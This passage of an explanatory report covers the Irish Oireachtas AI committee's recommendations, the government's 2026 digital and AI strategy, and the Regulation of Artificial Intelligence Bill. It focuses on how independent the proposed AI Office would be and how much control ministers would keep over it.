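It is not clear whether Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, or the ministers responsible for public expenditure and digitalisation have appeared before the committee. In 2026, Gibney said the Minister for Enterprise "must meet" the committee to discuss what regulations could prevent mass unemployment from AI, which suggests he had not yet done so on that subject. In the Social Democrats' *Government has no plan for unemployment caused by rise of AI*, she cited Meta's plan to lay off 10% of its employees. Meta had 1,800 staff in Ireland, 40% fewer than three years before.

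Those figures show that a large employer was shrinking, but not how much of the decline AI caused. There was still a good case for hearing from Burke, because although a Minister of State can explain the policy on AI, a full member of the cabinet can more easily commit the government to spending on retraining or to new redundancy laws.

### The 2026 strategy

Smyth had promised periodic updates to the AI strategy. Smyth explained in *Ireland can be an international leader in AI* that the Programme for Government also committed to updating the separate National Digital Strategy. In 2026 the government combined the two subjects in a single strategy, "Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future", which runs to 2030 and follows the 2024 refresh as the government's main plan for AI.

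Combining them makes some sense, because a firm that still keeps its records on paper can't do much with AI. But members may find progress on AI harder to follow if they have to separate it from progress on broadband or online services.

VideoParlament's *Aindrias Moynihan*, an automated summary of a parliamentary speech, lists some of the business measures. They include an initiative called AI Good for Business, a national roadshow on AI and digital technology, and advice from Enterprise Ireland and the Local Enterprise Offices, which support Irish firms. The summary also mentions skills measures to protect jobs, and an "observatory" of AI readiness in business that would publish case studies and guidance for small firms. If the summary is accurate, this observatory would serve a different purpose from the one the Council proposed, because case studies of successful firms would not show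 where people were losing work.

Just over 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 15%, according to Central Statistics Office figures cited in the summary. Since most firms were not yet using it, a government that wanted AI's economic benefits had a reason to keep encouraging them to adopt it.

Smyth emphasised trust more in 2026 than she had at the July hearing. In *Shaping a connected, competitive, and trusted digital Ireland*, she wrote that she was focused on making sure consumers and businesses could trust AI, while helping companies become more productive. But the government still did a lot of its work with business. In July 2026 the Department of Enterprise asked firms of all sizes what made it hard for them to benefit from AI, and Smyth called the consultation a chance for them to "directly influence Ireland's approach to AI adoption". Consulting firms is a sensible way to design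 support for them, but the department would not learn much from it about their employees' experience.

These measures continue the emphasis on adoption that Gibney had criticised. The skills measures partly respond to the concern about jobs, although training helps only if there are suitable jobs to move into. In 2026, Gibney was still saying that the government had no plan for unemployment caused by AI.

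### Ireland's reputation for light-touch regulation

In November 2026, music industry witnesses told the committee that Ireland is seen as light-touch on AI regulation because it relies on technology companies. James Geoghegan, a TD from the governing party Fine Gael, called one spokesman's remarks "fairly charged", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026).

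The witnesses described how Ireland looks from abroad, which is weaker evidence than a record of how its regulators treat companies. They also had an interest in stricter rules, since AI companies train their models on music and can compete with the people who make it. But their point about dependence was close to what Smyth had said in July 2025, when she credited data centres with attracting companies to Ireland. A government that values those companies can still regulate them firmly, but it has more to lose if they leave.

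The committee planned to question the Department of Enterprise about the remarks. It is not clear whether it had done so by early December.

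## What did the committee's reports ask for, and what did the government do?

The committee published an interim report with 85 recommendations on 16 December 2025 and another with 39 on 9 June 2026, and was finalising a third in October 2026. Both published reports called for an independent AI Office. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, which the government published on 19 June 2026, would establish the Office as an independent statutory body, but the enterprise minister would choose its first board and could direct some of its work. It is not clear whether the government has formally replied to either report.

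### The first interim report

The committee's first hearings, from June to November 2025, included general sessions on how Ireland was dealing with AI and others on children, older people and disabled people. Malcolm Byrne, then the chair, wrote about the report in The Journal the day it came out (*Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI*). He said members were still studying public services and would later turn to healthcare, education, the creative industries and energy.

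The committee asked for an "immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach" to AI, led by the AI Office. According to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*, its other recommendations included:

- a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology;
- a national register of AI risks;
- yearly public reports from every public body that uses AI in its services, covering the benefits, the disadvantages and any inequalities it has found;
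- duties on online platforms to stop misinformation campaigns from using recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, and to switch these systems off by default;
- a permanent AI committee.

Ministers could probably introduce the yearly reports without a new law. The reports would help the public see where AI had made a service worse, but a small agency with a transcription tool would have the same reporting duty as a department that uses AI to assess claims. Ireland has less freedom to set its own rules for recommender systems, because the EU's Digital Services Act already regulates them. The Dáil and Seanad would have to decide whether to keep the committee after June 2027.

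The committee also wanted Ireland to treat the EU AI Act as a "minimum baseline", according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. In a paper from February 2025, before the committee existed, the enterprise department had ruled out adding to firms' obligations in Irish legislation. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a guide that the parliament's library prepared for TDs and senators, quotes that paper. The government kept to this position in the 2026 bill. The committee's idea is easier to apply to the State's own use of AI, because the government can set stricter rules for its own staff.

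The government did not have to reply unless the Dáil debated the report. The Dáil scheduled statements on AI in January 2026, and the parliament's library wrote a briefing for them. Statements let ministers and TDs discuss a subject without voting on it. It is unclear whether ministers used the statements to answer the committee's recommendations.

### The second and third reports

The second report concentrated on how Ireland should govern AI, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), which drew on RTÉ's coverage. The committee called strong regulation "essential" and pointed to people harmed by AI failures in other countries. It wanted equal emphasis on the environment, human rights, workers' rights, women's rights, child protection and equality. It also asked for mandatory public registers of the AI used in public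 services, which would complement the yearly reports on how well that AI was working in the first set of recommendations.

The committee repeated its request for a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public study a question and make recommendations. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, argued for one in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said AI would change every sector of the economy and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that it could affect up to 40% of jobs in Ireland. He also mentioned National Youth Council of Ireland research that found children as young as 13 were worried about AI's effects on their job prospects and online safety.

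Geoghegan, a member of the governing coalition, was publicly pressing ministers to act. He argued that earlier citizens' assemblies had helped the country agree on difficult issues. The best known considered abortion before the public voted on it in a referendum. AI is a much broader subject, so to produce advice that ministers could act on, an assembly would need a narrower question, such as how the State should use AI in welfare decisions.

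In October 2026, Brennan reported a claim that members had tried to weaken the third report while the committee was finalising it (*Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*). It is unclear whether the committee had published the report by early December.

### Where to put the AI Office

In March 2025 the government named eight existing regulators to enforce the EU AI Act, each in its own sector. By September the list had grown to 15 and included the media regulator, the health service and the Workplace Relations Commission. The government also needed a central body to coordinate the regulators and deal with the European Commission. In July 2025 it made the enterprise minister responsible for dealing with the Commission, and it planned to put the new AI Office in the minister's department.

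The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, opposed this plan at the committee in October 2025. RTÉ reported that the ICCL wanted an independent office, similar to the Data Protection Commission, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. The ICCL's executive director, Joe O'Brien, also asked for more clarity on how the State would decide to use AI in public services and how it would inform the people affected, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025).

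There was a good case for moving the Office. The enterprise department tries to attract technology companies and encourages firms to adopt AI, so it might be reluctant to support strict enforcement against them. The State also uses AI, and an office under a minister could find it awkward to criticise another part of the government. But a department can set up a unit quickly with existing staff, while a separate agency needs a law, a board and its own administration.

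In recommendations 3 and 4 of its first report, the committee asked for the Office to have the "necessary" independence, technical experts and resources. This wording could allow an office within a department. Byrne wrote more directly in The Journal that the Office "must be independent". He welcomed the money the government had set aside for it in the Budget, but did not want it to be only a "thou shalt not" body. He thought it should also help small firms, civil society groups and public bodies use AI safely, and support the sectoral regulators.

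By June 2026 the committee was asking for a standalone State agency with its own budget. FoxxeLabs reported that the government still planned to keep the Office in the department. The government approved its bill for publication only eight days after the report, which was too little time to redesign 139 sections in response. The ICCL's evidence and the first report came early enough that they could have influenced the change, but the library's guide doesn't link them to it.

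### Scrutiny by a different committee

In pre-legislative scrutiny, a committee examines the outline of a bill before the government publishes the full text. On 28 January 2026 the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, sent this bill's outline to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, not the AI committee. This was the normal procedure, since the enterprise committee follows his department's work.

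The enterprise committee held hearings on 4 February, 15 April, 6 May and 13 May. It examined the outline together with a separate bill on data because Burke intended to merge the two. The published AI bill does not contain the data provisions, however. The committee also invited the public to comment on the role of the AI Office, the effects on workers and businesses, and safeguards for people's rights.

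As a result, the AI committee had no formal part in examining the law closest to its subject. It could still question ministers about the plans and publish recommendations, as it did in June, and its members could propose amendments as individual TDs and senators. But the enterprise committee examined the outline, heard from witnesses about particular provisions and was expected to report on them. Even the enterprise committee may have had limited influence, because, according to Lynch and Davis, it had not published its report by 23 June, the day before the Dáil was due to debate the bill.

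The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the State's human rights body, gave evidence at the last hearing. In *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), IHREC objected that ministers would have too much control over the AI Office. It argued that the outline was inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the EU AI Act, which requires national authorities to work independently and without bias.

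The strength of that argument depends on what the Act means by independence. Ireland had already named the ministers for enterprise and transport among the authorities that apply the Act, so the government evidently thought a minister could meet the requirement. A minister may be able to judge a company's product impartially, but this is harder when the company is a large employer or the product belongs to another department.

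IHREC also wanted more powers and money for nine public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the Data Protection Commission, the Ombudsman for Children and IHREC itself. Article 77 of the Act lets such bodies demand documents about high-risk AI systems when they need them for their work. IHREC stood to benefit, but the request was reasonable, because a right to see technical documents is of little use to a body without staff who can understand them.

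The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked for a mandatory register of the AI systems that public bodies use, as the AI committee did a month later. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, warned against an oversight system that put "speed and industry interests" ahead of accountability. It is not clear whether the government replied to IHREC directly.

### The Office in the published bill

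The bill formally names the AI Office of Ireland Oifig IS na hÉireann. The office would coordinate the regulators, help them share information and find experts, promote innovation and AI literacy, inform people about their rights, and advise the minister. It would also replace the minister as Ireland's contact point under the EU AI Act. Burke called it a "strong, independent institution".

Lynch and Davis set out who would make the main decisions about its leadership and staff.

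| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the first chair and the other six board members | The enterprise minister |
| Appointing later board members | The minister, after recommendations from the Public Appointments Service |
| Removing a board member | The minister, on grounds listed in the bill |
| Appointing the chief executive | The board, with the minister's consent; the minister may choose the first one before the Office opens |
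| Removing the chief executive | The board, after considering the minister's view |
| Setting the number of staff | The Office, with the agreement of the enterprise and public expenditure ministers |

The minister would have the most influence at the start, when the Office chooses its priorities and hires its first staff. After that, the Public Appointments Service, which recruits for State bodies, would make it harder to fill the board with political allies. Ordinary members could serve for at most eight years, and their terms would be staggered, so no minister could easily replace the whole board at once. Serving TDs, senators, members of the European Parliament and councillors could not join the board.

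Section 9 of the bill makes the Office independent in its work but requires it to take account of government policy. Under section 11, the minister could direct it in writing to comply with a particular policy on AI. The minister could use this power over tasks such as promoting innovation, but not over fines or the Office's work in coordinating regulators and giving them access to experts. The Office would have to obey, but the minister would have to lay each direction before the Dáil and Seanad, where members could challenge it.

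These limits address part of IHREC's objection, because they protect the work closest to enforcement. But the published bill gives the minister more power over the regulatory sandbox than the outline did. The outline would have let the Office write the sandbox's guidelines, while the bill lets the minister set its conditions in regulations.

The sectoral regulators, rather than the Office, would investigate most companies. Independent adjudicators would decide most cases, including any fines, and the High Court would confirm their decisions. The Office would nominate the adjudicators and the minister would appoint them, with power to refuse only those who lacked the qualifications or independence required. The ICCL had in mind something more like the Data Protection Commission, which investigates companies and imposes fines itself. The arrangement also makes the Office's mixed role less of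 a problem, because a body that promotes AI would not be deciding whether a particular AI company had broken the law.

The bill's funding provisions are less reassuring. The Office would need ministers' agreement on staff numbers, and Lynch and Davis do not mention any guaranteed budget. A government that disliked the Office's work could weaken it by keeping it small. The Budget allocation that Byrne welcomed was a start, but the Office will need money every year.

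The State's auditor would check the Office's accounts, and the chief executive would have to answer to the Committee of Public Accounts, which examines public spending. Other Oireachtas committees could require the chief executive to attend, except to discuss matters before a court or tribunal. If a committee disputed that the exception applied, the chief executive could ask the High Court to decide. The AI committee would therefore have more power over the chief executive than over a minister, who can decline to attend.

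The public would have less access, because freedom of information law would cover only records about the Office's general administration. Journalists could ask about its spending, for example, but not its advice to a regulator. IHREC and the AI committee had requested a register of public bodies' AI systems. The bill instead creates an "AI register" that would mainly record prohibited uses of AI, serious incidents and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity.

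### The bill's progress

The bill passed its Second Stage, the Dáil's debate on its general principles, on 24 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). The bill had been published five days earlier. Lynch and Davis ran out of time for a planned detailed comparison of Ireland's system with those of other EU countries, but they noted that Spain already had a dedicated agency that supervises AI companies and acts as the country's contact point.

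The Office was due to open by August 2026. It is not clear when the bill became law or whether the Office opened on time. Even after the bill passed, the minister would have to make orders to bring it into force and establish the Office.

A delay to the Irish bill would do less harm than the committee might have expected in 2025, because the EU has postponed much of the work. Rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. But McCann FitzGerald reported that companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the new ban on tools that generate sexual images without consent. Regulators need the powers in the bill to enforce that ban fully.

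### Coordination across government

The committee's first report proposed that the AI Office lead an approach across the whole government. Under the bill, the office would coordinate regulators but have no authority over government departments, so it could not do this. The minister could add to its functions by order, but a new agency would still find it hard to tell an established department what to do. Ministers meeting together are better placed to settle disagreements between departments and decide who pays.

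In November 2026, officials prepared a paper on AI and public service reform for a cabinet committee due to meet on the 16th. They told ministers that AI should prompt them to rethink how the government operates and should improve services and waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). This is closer to the coordination the AI committee wanted, though public services are only one part of that coordination. It is not clear whether the government presented the work as a response to the AI committee.

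The same is true of the forum on AI's effects at work. The Taoiseach announced it in October while urging critics of AI to focus on its benefits, The Irish Times reported. The forum could help employers and workers discuss changes before they happen, but it would still need the data on jobs that the committee wanted the AI Observatory to collect.
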